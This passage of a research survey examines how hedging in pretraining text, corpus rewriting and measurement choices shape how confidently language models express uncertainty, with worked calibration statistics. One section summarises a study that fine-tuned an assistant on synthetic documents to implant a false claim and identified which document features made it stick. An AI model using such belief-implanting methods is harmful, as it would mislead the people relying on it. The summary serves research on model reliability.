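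Larger models still changed how certain the text sounded, though sometimes in a different direction from smaller ones. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku. The full GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1% of cases but raised it in only 15.1%, so it lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. The choice of model could therefore determine whether a rewritten corpus becomes more or less assertive.

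All of these tests used short prompts like those an ordinary user might write, and none trained a model on the output, so any effect on pretraining corpora is an inference. Developers may use longer and more careful instructions, and they tend to rewrite whole documents, most of which are not scientific findings or radiology reports. Belem and colleagues ran a smaller test on 500 academic abstracts. Models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This test is closer to what developers do, but the researchers have not yet checked their document-level judge against human ratings.

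The effect on a whole corpus would also depend on how much of it is rewritten. If rewriting removed a quarter of the hedges from a fifth of the corpus, the overall hedging rate would fall by 5%, from 1,590 to about 1,510 hedges per million words in the invented example above. An audit would count this as a change within registers if the pages kept their original format, but as a change in the mix of registers if the model turned forum threads into encyclopedia-style articles.

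Instructions can reduce the bias without making the rewrites accurate. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same level of certainty, increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but one or the other still occurred in around 40% of the scientific rewrites. A developer who used such a prompt might find the same hedging rate before and after rewriting, even though some well-supported claims had gained hedges and some doubtful ones had lost them. To detect this, the developer would have to compare each claim with its original.

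## Measuring how certain a model sounds

Filtering or rewriting a corpus may change how much hedging it contains, but researchers have to study a model's own writing to learn whether the change affected the model. They need different procedures for base models and assistants because an assistant will usually answer a question, while a base model may continue it with a second question or the rest of a quiz.

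### Base models

The simplest procedure is to give a base model many short, neutral openings and count the markers of hedging and certainty in what it writes next. "Magnesium supplements" is fairly neutral, while "Experts still disagree about whether" invites hedging. A base model imitates the register of the text it continues, so the investigator should use openings from several registers and report the results for each separately. As for a corpus, the investigator can count markers with a word list or detector, which someone should first check by hand on the model's own text.

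Measuring how often a model hedges takes a lot of samples. If 80 of 1,000 continuations contain a hedge, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.3% to 9.7%. A second model that hedged in 100 of 1,000 would not be clearly different. With 5,000 continuations from each model, the same two rates would be clearly different.

The investigator can also compare the probabilities a model gives to a hedged and a bare version of the same claim. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum over its tokens:

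log P(sentence) = Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens).

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, scored statements such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" this way, with and without words like "possibly" or "certainly". They used the scores to see which of several countries a model preferred, but the scores could also show how strongly it prefers a bare claim to a hedged one.

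The hedged version has an extra word, which nearly always makes it less probable, even for a cautious model. Averaging the tokens' log probabilities instead of adding them reduces this penalty, but the result is no longer the sentence's log probability. In Kissling and colleagues' tests, averaging also made models much worse at picking the right answer.

A better method is to compare two models on the same pair of sentences. Suppose the hedged version is one-twentieth as likely as the bare one for model A and one-tenth as likely for model B. The extra word is the same for both models, so B's odds of using the hedged version over the bare one are twice A's.

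Researchers should also word each claim in several ways. Kissling and colleagues found that confidence averaged over five wordings matched accuracy much better than confidence from a single wording. For one model with 6.7 billion parameters, averaging cut the calibration error from 0.154 to 0.024.

Comparing probabilities can reveal a preference too weak to show up in a few thousand samples, but only for the hedges the investigator thought to test. Sampling captures any hedge the model uses, as long as the counting method detects it.

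### Three ways to question an assistant

With an assistant, the investigator can collect free answers, ask for hedging, or ask for a numerical rating.

For free answers, the prompt is an ordinary question that doesn't mention certainty. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) gives instructions for this type of audit. One AI system, the auditor, questions another about contested topics, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation. The auditor must not tell the model to sound certain or to avoid hedges. A program then flags every answer that contains no hedging marker.

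Free-form answers are closest to what users see, but they may contain too few hedges to study. When Yona and colleagues asked five GPT and Gemini models for one-sentence answers to factual questions, none of them expressed any uncertainty, even when they gave different answers to the same question. On a test like this, two models could sound equally certain even if one had learned from much more cautious text.

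Telling the model to hedge whenever it is unsure solves that problem. The results show how well the model can put its uncertainty into words, but not how often it would do so unasked. The instruction might also hide a habit learned in pretraining, because the model would be following the instruction instead.

For a numerical self-rating, the model gives its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. These ratings are easy to score, but Terranova and colleagues found that models favoured multiples of five. Models also sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence, whether in words or numbers, on questions with four options, where a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

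### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual measure of how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. The investigator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

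Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 50% | 0.05 |
| 30 | 75% | 60% | 0.15 |
| 50 | 95% | 70% | 0.25 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.18, so confidence and accuracy differ by 18 percentage points on average.

To calculate ECE for hedged answers, the investigator first has to turn words into numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small model to do this from people's ratings of hedged sentences. They then compared all three ways of questioning an assistant on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. These are some of the calibration errors, leaving out questions that a model declined to answer:

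| Model | Free answers | Requested hedging | Numerical rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was much better calibrated than GPT-5 when asked to hedge, but slightly worse in free answers and numerical ratings. Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on the method used.

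A model that is right half the time could say "it's fifty-fifty" after every answer and get a perfect ECE of 0 without indicating which answers to trust. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was given more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.82 with requested hedging but 0.49 with numerical ratings, whereas GPT-5 scored 0.53 and 0.72.

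The choice of bins also affects ECE. Some fixed bins may be nearly empty, so Kissling and colleagues put the same number of answers in each bin. Terranova and colleagues spread each hedge over several bins to reflect the different ways readers interpret it.

### Why counting markers isn't enough

A marker rate measures how often a model hedges, but not whether the hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, get 600 right, and hedge 100 answers. The first hedges at random, so about 60 of its hedged answers are right and 40 are wrong. The second hedges 90 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Both have a marker rate of 10%, but only the second model's hedges help a reader spot wrong answers.

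A very low hedging rate can still indicate a problem. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a *Columbia Journalism Review* test in which ChatGPT gave wrong answers about news articles 67% of the time and hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedged response was wrong, about 60% of all responses were wrong and unhedged.

Ulmer and colleagues use a statistic called Yule's Y to measure whether markers fall on the right answers. In its standard form, it is

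Y = (√(*ad*) − √(*bc*)) / (√(*ad*) + √(*bc*)),

where *a* is the number of hedged wrong answers, *b* hedged right answers, *c* boosted wrong answers and *d* boosted right answers. It is 1 if the model hedges only wrong answers and boosts only right ones, 0 if there is no connection, and −1 if the model does the reverse.

With 30 hedged wrong answers, 10 hedged right, 10 boosted wrong and 50 boosted right,

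Y = (√1,500 − √100) / (√1,500 + √100) ≈ (38.7 − 10) / (38.7 + 10) ≈ 0.59.

If the model hedged ten times as many answers in the same proportions, Y would still be 0.59. Y therefore measures the model's judgment about which answers to hedge but not how often it hedges, so an investigator also needs the marker rate.

Yule's Y also leaves out bare assertions, which make up most of what many models write. The investigator can include them by comparing hedged answers with all unhedged ones. For the two example models that hedge 10% of their answers, Y is then 0 for the model that hedges at random and 0.61 for the other.

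### Faithfulness

ECE and Yule's Y both compare wording with accuracy. Faithfulness instead compares it with how consistently the model gives the same answer. Yona and colleagues, who introduced this measure, define it as

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all claims in the answer.

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to a claim, judging only from the model's wording. Confidence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. Yona and colleagues collected 20 repeated answers to each question and used Gemini Ultra to estimate both.

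Suppose a model writes, "Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania. I think it was founded in 1958." The first claim has a decisiveness of 1, and one of the 20 repeated answers contradicts it, so confidence is 0.95. The second has a decisiveness of 0.6, but 14 of the 20 give another year, so confidence is 0.3. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.05 and 0.3, which average 0.175, so faithfulness is 1 − 0.175 = 0.825.

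Averaging faithfulness over many answers can be misleading. If a model always sounds certain, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so it looks faithful on easy questions without ever adjusting its wording. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted answers into ten confidence bands and weighted each band equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 on this measure.

The five models scored 0.52 to 0.57 when they weren't asked to hedge. When they were asked, the best score rose to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of two question sets, but most scores stayed below 0.6. The models did add hedges, but often to answers they gave consistently. All five were released by 2024, so newer models may do better.

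### Whether models use markers consistently

A model could use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. For example, it might write "perhaps" only before answers that it gives 90% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly. Readers would misunderstand it, but a researcher who knew this pattern could work out how confident it was.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They asked the models to use at most one uncertainty marker per sentence when unsure, and calculated each model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing each marker. They then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with the same marker.

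Within a single dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When the average came from one dataset and the test sentences from another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Markers also tended to correspond to higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, so the same word could indicate different levels of confidence on easy and hard questions.

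Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, which accounted for much of the apparent consistency in how most models ranked their markers across datasets. Without it, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was unaffected. For most of the models in this analysis, whether an answer contains a hedge is a better indicator of internal confidence than which hedge it contains. Larger models used each marker more consistently but didn't distinguish more clearly between markers.

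Terranova and colleagues compared internal and expressed confidence in seven languages, using 23 models and 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. The probabilities that models gave to the answer letters matched accuracy best, followed by the consistency of repeated answers, then hedges, and finally numerical ratings. But when the researchers removed the answer options and retested some of the assistants, hedges did slightly better than token probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.49 compared with 0.54. In open-ended text, a token's probability also reflects how natural the wording is.

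Asking a model to express its confidence in words can also distort the internal measure. The calibration error of the letter probabilities rose from 0.11 with a plain prompt to 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a verbal expression of confidence. Researchers who want both measures should collect them with separate prompts.

Native readers need to score hedges in other languages. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings than most other groups to the least certain expressions, while Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to the most certain ones.

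### How models' hedging compares with people's

To compare models with people, researchers need to give both the same task. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), human and AI persuaders chatted with people taking a quiz and tried to steer them towards an answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders, who could earn bonuses for success, used hedging terms about 40% more often than the two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models therefore hedged at about 71% of the human rate, compared with Mahapatra's average of 83% for other kinds of text.

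The models also used more words like "absolutely" and "completely". The results for other boosters were mixed, perhaps because the list included common words with many uses, such as "so" and "right". Neither list of strengthening words included "definitely", which both models used repeatedly in the published sample chats, so the counts may understate how assertive the models were.

This is good evidence of how these two models argue, but weaker evidence of how they normally write, because they were instructed to persuade. It also doesn't show where the difference came from, since both models had gone through post-training.

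### What can distort the results

**Prompt wording.** Small changes to a prompt can alter how a model uses hedges. When Liu and Cohan told four models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, the average confidence levels associated with different markers moved closer together, which made the markers harder to tell apart. Asking for a one-sentence answer may also leave little room for a hedge.

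**Role and topic.** Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined settings. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed some uncertainty. The match between expressed uncertainty and accuracy also varied widely between settings.

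The models' use of markers varied by subject too. Ulmer and colleagues found that markers common in collections of human text also tended to be common in the models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. For any two markers, the one more common in the human text was also more common in the answers about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. Models that learn their hedges from their training text would show this pattern, but it is weak evidence that they do, because "I think" is more common than "it is conceivable" in almost any English. The researchers also didn't know whether the models had trained on those collections.

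Answer length can distort measures of hedging. The human persuaders hedged more per word than Claude, but they wrote an average of only 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70. At those lengths, Claude would have used about three and a half times as many hedges per chat. Counting the share of chats with at least one hedge might therefore have made Claude look more cautious than the humans.

Decoding temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Suppose a model has learned to hedge 30% of the time after a certain opening and to use one unhedged wording the other 70%. At a temperature of 1, it will hedge in 30% of samples. At 0.5, the rate falls to about 16%, and at 0 the model never hedges because it always picks the likelier option. To measure what a base model learned, investigators should sample at a temperature of 1, without settings that remove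 unlikely words.

Yona and colleagues always took the most likely next token when generating the answers they scored, which might partly explain why they saw no hedges in free answers. Liu and Cohan list temperature among the factors they did not test.

Model judges make errors even on hedged sentences. When Tao and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the confidence of sentences from 0 to 100, its typical error against human ratings was about 14 or 17 points, depending on the prompt. Their own small model had a typical error of 7 points. But only 64 of the 1,622 test sentences were in the high-confidence group, where Tao and colleagues put bare assertions. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well judges rate bare assertions, the sentences models write most often in free answers.

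The confidence score that a judge assigns to bare answers can determine the result. If a model gives 100 bare answers and 60 are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40 when the judge treats each answer as 100% confident, but 0.20 when the judge treats each as 80% confident. Investigators should therefore check whether models rank differently when bare answers get a different score.

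## Experiments that vary the pretraining text

Researchers could test whether hedging in pretraining text makes a model sound less certain by training two models on the same documents, with one copy reworded to hedge more. No one seems to have published this experiment. Some studies change the training text carefully but don't measure how certain the models sound. Others measure this, but in models that also differ in language, size and length of training.

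### One register at a time

Myntti and colleagues trained 12 models, each on a single kind of web text, such as news, opinion or how-to pages, and five more on mixtures. All 17 had the same Llama design, 1.71 billion parameters and the same training settings, and each trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They used a lightly cleaned version of the corpus because cleaning rules might remove more of some kinds of text than of others.

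The register of the pretraining text clearly affected benchmark scores. How-to pages and descriptions of people or things produced the best single-register models, and opinion came fourth. News did surprisingly badly, scoring in a lower group with forum discussions and speech. A model trained on the natural mix of registers beat all the single-register models, and one trained on a mixture of how-to, descriptive and opinion pages scored higher still. Adding forum or spoken text to that mixture lowered the scores.

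None of these scores measures how certain the models sounded, because all nine benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. A model gets the same score whether it would write "perhaps" or "definitely" in a free-form answer. A developer who followed the results would add opinion pages and cut forum posts without knowing how this would affect hedging.

Even if someone measured certainty in these models, a difference between the forum model and the news model might not come from hedging, because forum posts also differ from news in topic, vocabulary and length. An investigator could still run a narrower test by giving both models the same encyclopedia-style openings and counting the hedges in what they write. If the forum model hedged more, its habits would have carried over from one register to another.

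Three of the text types had fewer than 100 billion tokens, so training on them repeated some documents. The spoken model was trained on its text about three times over, and the lyrics model about five. Myntti and colleagues argue that a few repetitions do little harm to benchmark scores. Repetition might matter more for hedging, because a model that memorises particular interviews would also memorise their hedges.

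### Adding, removing and tagging documents

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closest to an experiment that deliberately raises the share of one kind of text. The researchers added positive synthetic documents about AI to the training data, with or without filtering out existing discussion of AI. They tested the models for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers would not want) and for personality traits such as the "Big Five". Filtering helped only slightly once the new documents were added, and the benefit shrank after post-training.

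If hedging works the same way, adding cautious text might change a model more than removing assertive text does. But a filter can find and remove discussion of AI because it is a single topic, while hedges and bare assertions appear on almost every page. Personality tests also don't measure how certain a model sounds when it answers a factual question.

Researchers can also label documents instead of adding or removing them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address before its text, so that the model could learn which sites go with which kinds of writing. The last 10% of training omitted the addresses so that the model would also work without them. Adding a real or invented address to a prompt could then steer what the model wrote.

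The same method might work with labels such as "hedged" and "assertive". One model could then produce both styles, so differences between training runs could not explain the result. This would show that the model had learned to tell the styles apart, but not which one it would use without a label.

Training with labels can also have side effects. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this using artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text they were continuing when prompts were short, but with longer prompts they caught up and did better on downstream tasks. Many factual questions are only a few words long, so a model trained with labels might hedge differently from one trained without them, even when the prompt contains no label.

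### Rewording the documents

The most controlled changes in wording come from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant on synthetic documents that supported a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Each run used 40,000 of these documents and as many ordinary web pages.

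The researchers had a Claude model revise particular features of the documents to learn which ones made them effective. The assistant became much more likely to adopt the claim when the documents supported it more clearly and directly, or when they agreed more closely with the rest of the invented story. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect.

Attributing the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference. This is some evidence against the idea, raised in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), that models learn to trust sources that look reliable. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

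This design changes the wording while keeping the model and the claim the same, which a comparison of registers can't do. But "clear and direct" writing can still be hedged, since a document can state the claim in full and add "probably". A vague document may instead mention the claim only in passing. Slocum and colleagues also measured only whether the assistant adopted the claim, not how firmly it stated it.

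Their result still matters for hedging. If cautious documents teach a fact less firmly, a model trained on them might hedge more because it is less sure of the fact or because it has copied the writers' style, and counting hedges could not distinguish the two causes.

### Training text that marks its own certainty

Web pages rarely indicate how reliable each of their claims is. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus whose text often does. The researchers generated about 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The main type of document has a question, a reasoning trace (working notes before the answer) and the answer. The notes use a compact set of symbols, including a filled circle for claims that are certain and an open circle for uncertain ones.

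About a fifth of the questions in this part of the corpus call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, for example because they are absurd or ambiguous. The researchers included these questions because a model trained on a corpus where every question gets a confident answer would learn to always answer.

Four models were trained on SYNTH by next-token prediction, with no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards, so whatever they learned about expressing certainty must have come from the pretraining text.

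The researchers asked each model about 500 subjects from the Wikipedia articles. Another language model split every answer into separate facts and checked them against the article. The researchers then compared answers whose notes had mostly "certain" symbols with answers whose notes had mostly "uncertain" ones. The table gives the average share of facts that the article supported.

| Parameters | Mostly "certain" notes | Mostly "uncertain" notes |
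|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 321 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 594 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13.2 billion (1.05 billion active at a time) | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In the three larger models, the symbols predicted how accurate the answer would be. The researchers write that the larger models separated the two groups most cleanly, but the gap between the averages is widest in the 321-million-parameter model. The results don't show exactly how large a model has to be for the symbols to predict accuracy, because no model had between 56 million and 321 million parameters, and the smallest also used a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

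All four models also stated fewer facts after uncertain notes. The number fell by about 15–20% in the larger models and by 9% in the smallest, from 11.7 to 10.6. The smallest model had apparently learned to state fewer facts after such notes, but those it stated were no less accurate than usual.

The scoring adds some doubt about the size of the gaps. About 6% of the extracted facts came from refusals and were statements about the speaker, such as "the speaker is afraid". Most of these statements were counted as unsupported. The researchers think these statements made the gaps slightly smaller, but they would have made the gaps larger if refusals mostly followed uncertain notes.

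The symbols also appear in the notes rather than the answer, so a user who sees only the answer might read a firm statement that followed an uncertain note. The result is good evidence that a model can learn informative markers in pretraining, but weak evidence about how certain its answers sound.

Refusals are easier for a user to see. The largest model declined to answer 20% of the time on subjects from the training articles and 67% of the time on 600 other Wikipedia subjects chosen for similar popularity. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable facts were right on the first group and 62% on the second, so it declined more often on the group where its answers were less accurate.

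OLMoE, a model of similar active size trained on web text and then on instructions, declined only 1% and 7% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SYNTH, because OLMoE trained on a hundred times as many tokens and had post-training. OLMoE was also more accurate on the new subjects, where 81% of its checkable facts were right, so declining was warranted less often.

The researchers also ran better-controlled comparisons, but didn't measure certainty in them. They trained two other 594-million-parameter models with the same design and number of steps, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. Both needed post-training before they could answer multiple-choice questions properly, and the researchers compared only their benchmark scores with the SYNTH model's. It would have been especially useful to know how often the Wikipedia model declined to answer, because its text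 covered many of the same facts as SYNTH without the symbols or the planned refusals.

In another run, they removed the reasoning notes from SYNTH but kept the questions and answers. The number of tokens, the training steps and the random seed stayed the same. Multiple-choice scores barely changed, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 42.6 to 33.5. Removing the confidence symbols might have contributed to the drop, but so might removing everything else in the notes. There was only one run of each kind, and scores on some other benchmarks moved by three or four points in either direction.

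### Models trained on different corpora

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) did count hedges in what base models wrote, and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They trained a 318-million-parameter model on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese writers used until the early 20th century. They compared it with four GPT-2 models trained on English web pages and three Japanese rinna models.

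The researchers first checked whether the models could tell real history from invented history. They used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)),

where *N* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 31 means that the model was on average about as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely ones.

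The Classical Chinese model had an average perplexity of 31.3 on descriptions of real events and 74.7 on descriptions of invented ones, 2.39 times as high. Descriptions that attached an invented act to a real event had the highest perplexity, at 132.8. In one of these, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, which he did in real life, and then presents the art of flying.

Next, the researchers asked familiar and unfamiliar questions, sampled at least 30 answers to each, and looked for markers of uncertainty such as "I don't know" and "perhaps". The last two columns give the percentage of answers with a marker.

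| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity, invented / real | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 | 2.39 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 | 1.70 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 | 2.09 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 | 2.47 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 2.51 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| rinna Small | 110 | 0.55 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| rinna Medium | 336 | 0.78 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
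| rinna 1B | 1,303 | 1.57 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The Classical Chinese model hedged more on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what a reader would want. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in the texts, where an official may begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model repeats this formula when a question resembles those dialogues. A question about the internet doesn't, so the model makes up an answer without hedging.

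Chen and colleagues conclude from the whole table that conventions in the training text "entirely" determine how often a model expresses uncertainty, and that what the model knows plays no part. The results fit this but are far from proving it, because the models also differ in language, corpus, size and length of training. In addition, the Classical Chinese rates are averages over seven saved versions of one model as it trained, while the other rates come from finished models. They acknowledge that seven versions from one training run aren't independent, and they call the difference between 8.3% and 3.5% suggestive.

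The question sets were also small. The rinna models answered five familiar and five unfamiliar questions, so each percentage comes from 150 answers and 0.7% is a single answer. Even with a count of zero, the true rate could still be about 2%.

The GPT-2 models answered 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions. The percentages for GPT-2 XL correspond to about 8 hedged answers out of 300 on familiar questions and 28 out of 600 on unfamiliar ones. If every answer were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 0.5 percentage points less hedging on unfamiliar questions to 4.5 points more. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is greater. GPT-2 XL may well hedge more on unfamiliar questions, but this test was too small to establish that.

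Chen and colleagues attribute the Japanese models' low hedging rates to Wikipedia, which they say contains few hedges, but the rinna models also trained on CC-100, a collection of web pages that probably supplied most of their text. The list of Japanese markers may also catch a smaller share of hedges than the English list does, and the researchers call their keyword counts crude. Most importantly, their claim depends on comparing the models' hedging rates with those in the training corpora, which they don't do.

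The better evidence in the study comes from its four GPT-2 models, which all trained on the same web pages. The larger ones distinguished real from invented history more sharply, but they didn't clearly hedge more on unfamiliar questions. The Classical Chinese model showed the same pattern as it trained. Its perplexity ratio on a small set of prompts rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while its hedging on unfamiliar questions varied between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend.

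So a base model can get better at recognising false statements without hedging more. The two smallest rinna models aren't evidence for this, because they predicted real history no better than invented history.

However, the researchers measured perplexity, or how unexpected a prompt was to a model, which isn't quite the same as the model's internal confidence in an answer. A prompt about flying would be unusual in almost any old Chinese text, so its perplexity would be high even for a model that had learned nothing about Su Shi. A stricter test would use a prompt in which Su Shi presents an ordinary book that he never wrote.

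### When hedges carry information

Chen and colleagues argue that a model needs an explicit signal, such as training on human feedback, before it can answer "I don't know" at the right time. The SYNTH models had no human feedback, but their markers predicted accuracy, and the largest model declined to answer more often when it had less knowledge. Size can't explain the difference between the SYNTH models and the Classical Chinese model, since the second-smallest SYNTH model has 321 million parameters and the Classical Chinese model has 318 million.

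A likely explanation is that the markers in SYNTH were related to how reliable a claim was, while those in the Classical Chinese texts often expressed politeness. To see how much this could matter, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It is right 90% of the time on the half about well-known subjects and 50% of the time on the half about obscure ones. It hedges on each kind of question as often as the writers of its training text did.

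| Hedging in the training text | Well-known subjects hedged | Obscure subjects hedged | Right when hedged | Right when not hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly about doubt | 10% | 50% | 57% | 76% |
| Unrelated to the subject | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Mostly a courtesy | 50% | 10% | 83% | 64% |

In all three cases the model hedges 30% of its answers and gets 70% right. Its hedged answers are more likely to be wrong than its other answers in the first case, equally likely in the second and less likely in the third. Each time, the model has copied the pattern of hedging in its training text. Two corpora with identical hedging rates could therefore produce models whose hedges differ greatly in how reliably they indicate mistakes.

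The first case works only if the subjects that made the writers unsure are also ones the model learned little about. This is plausible for SYNTH, because the researchers used every section of the 10,000 or so most important articles but only the opening summary of most others, so the models saw less text about minor subjects. If the program that wrote the notes was also less certain when it had only a short summary, its symbols would tend to mark the subjects the models learned least about.

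It may be partly true of the web, where obscure questions get fewer pages and more guesses. But Zhou and colleagues' counts from Stack Exchange suggest that the third case also occurs, since people there write "I think" more often in answers than in questions.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* also supports this explanation. Its method only trains a model to reproduce example answers, much as pretraining does, with no reward for honesty, but the hedges in those examples match the model's own confidence. Hedges in ordinary web text can't match it as closely, because they reflect what the writers knew, not what the model will know.

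The explanation is still untested. The SYNTH researchers don't report how well the symbols in their corpus matched the reliability of the claims, or what happens to a model if the symbols are shuffled among the claims. Other differences between the SYNTH and Classical Chinese models could also matter. The 321-million-parameter SYNTH model trained on about 199 billion tokens, roughly 50 times as many as the Classical Chinese model. Its markers were special symbols in a fixed part of the document, which are probably easier to learn than hedges scattered through ordinary prose. Its training data also included many refusals.

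The two studies also measured different things. Chen and colleagues compared how often models hedged on familiar and unfamiliar questions, while the test of the SYNTH symbols compared accuracy after certain and uncertain notes. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. A fairer comparison would give both models identically worded questions, half about real people and half about invented ones.

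### Comparing models with the habits of human writers

Even without a controlled experiment, researchers can check whether models hedge as people do in similar settings. Ulmer and colleagues counted epistemic markers and percentages in public collections of news, books, Reddit comments and arXiv papers. The most common markers differed between these sources, as did the percentages. "100" was unusually frequent in newspapers, often in quotations from people who said they were completely certain, and "50" was much more frequent in books and Reddit comments than in arXiv papers.

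Commercial models' use of percentages followed these collections less closely than their use of markers did. The rank correlations were 0.06 to 0.47 for percentages and 0.33 to 0.53 for markers. At a correlation of 0.06, if one percentage is more common than another in human text, the models also use it more only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

These correlations would be stronger evidence if they were specific to a subject. If models learn how to hedge separately from each kind of writing, their answers to legal questions should hedge more like legal writing than like Reddit posts. Researchers can also look for the particular documents that influence how confident a model sounds, as Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) do in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*.

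Languages offer another natural comparison, because earlier linguistic research found that Japanese speakers tend to use hedges such as "I think", while speakers of German and Mandarin use more boosters. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) put the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o and two Llama models in five languages.

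GPT-4o followed this pattern. Crowdworkers rated the certainty of its expressions in each language, and judged 59% to be weak in Japanese, compared with about 4% in English. They judged 80% to be strong in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English.

GPT-4o sounded much surer in Mandarin than in Japanese, although its accuracy was almost the same, at 76% in Mandarin and 77% in Japanese. Differences in knowledge therefore don't explain the contrast. A habit learned from text in each language would produce this result, but so would several other things.

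The prompt is one possible explanation. To get the models to express certainty or doubt, Rathi and colleagues showed them ten sample answers in each language, five expressing certainty and five expressing uncertainty. They took the expressions from crowdworkers in each language. If the Japanese expressions were weaker overall, GPT-4o may have copied them from the prompt instead of reproducing a pattern learned in pretraining.

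Post-training in each language could also have had an effect, and people in different countries may rate the same level of certainty differently. The evidence about how speakers hedge came from earlier linguistic studies, not from counts of GPT-4o's training text.

The result for Japanese looks like the opposite of the result for the rinna models, which hardly hedged at all. Both can be right, because GPT-4o had to choose an expression of certainty to include, while the rinna models could leave it out. People who write in Japanese may prefer "I think" to "definitely" when they comment on their own certainty, but seldom comment on it in an encyclopedia article.

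## Separating pretraining from later training

GPT-4o may sound more confident in Mandarin than in Japanese because of its pretraining data, its post-training, or both. The same uncertainty applies to every assistant, because post-training can greatly change how often a model hedges. Measuring only the finished assistant therefore can't show how much of its confidence comes from pretraining.

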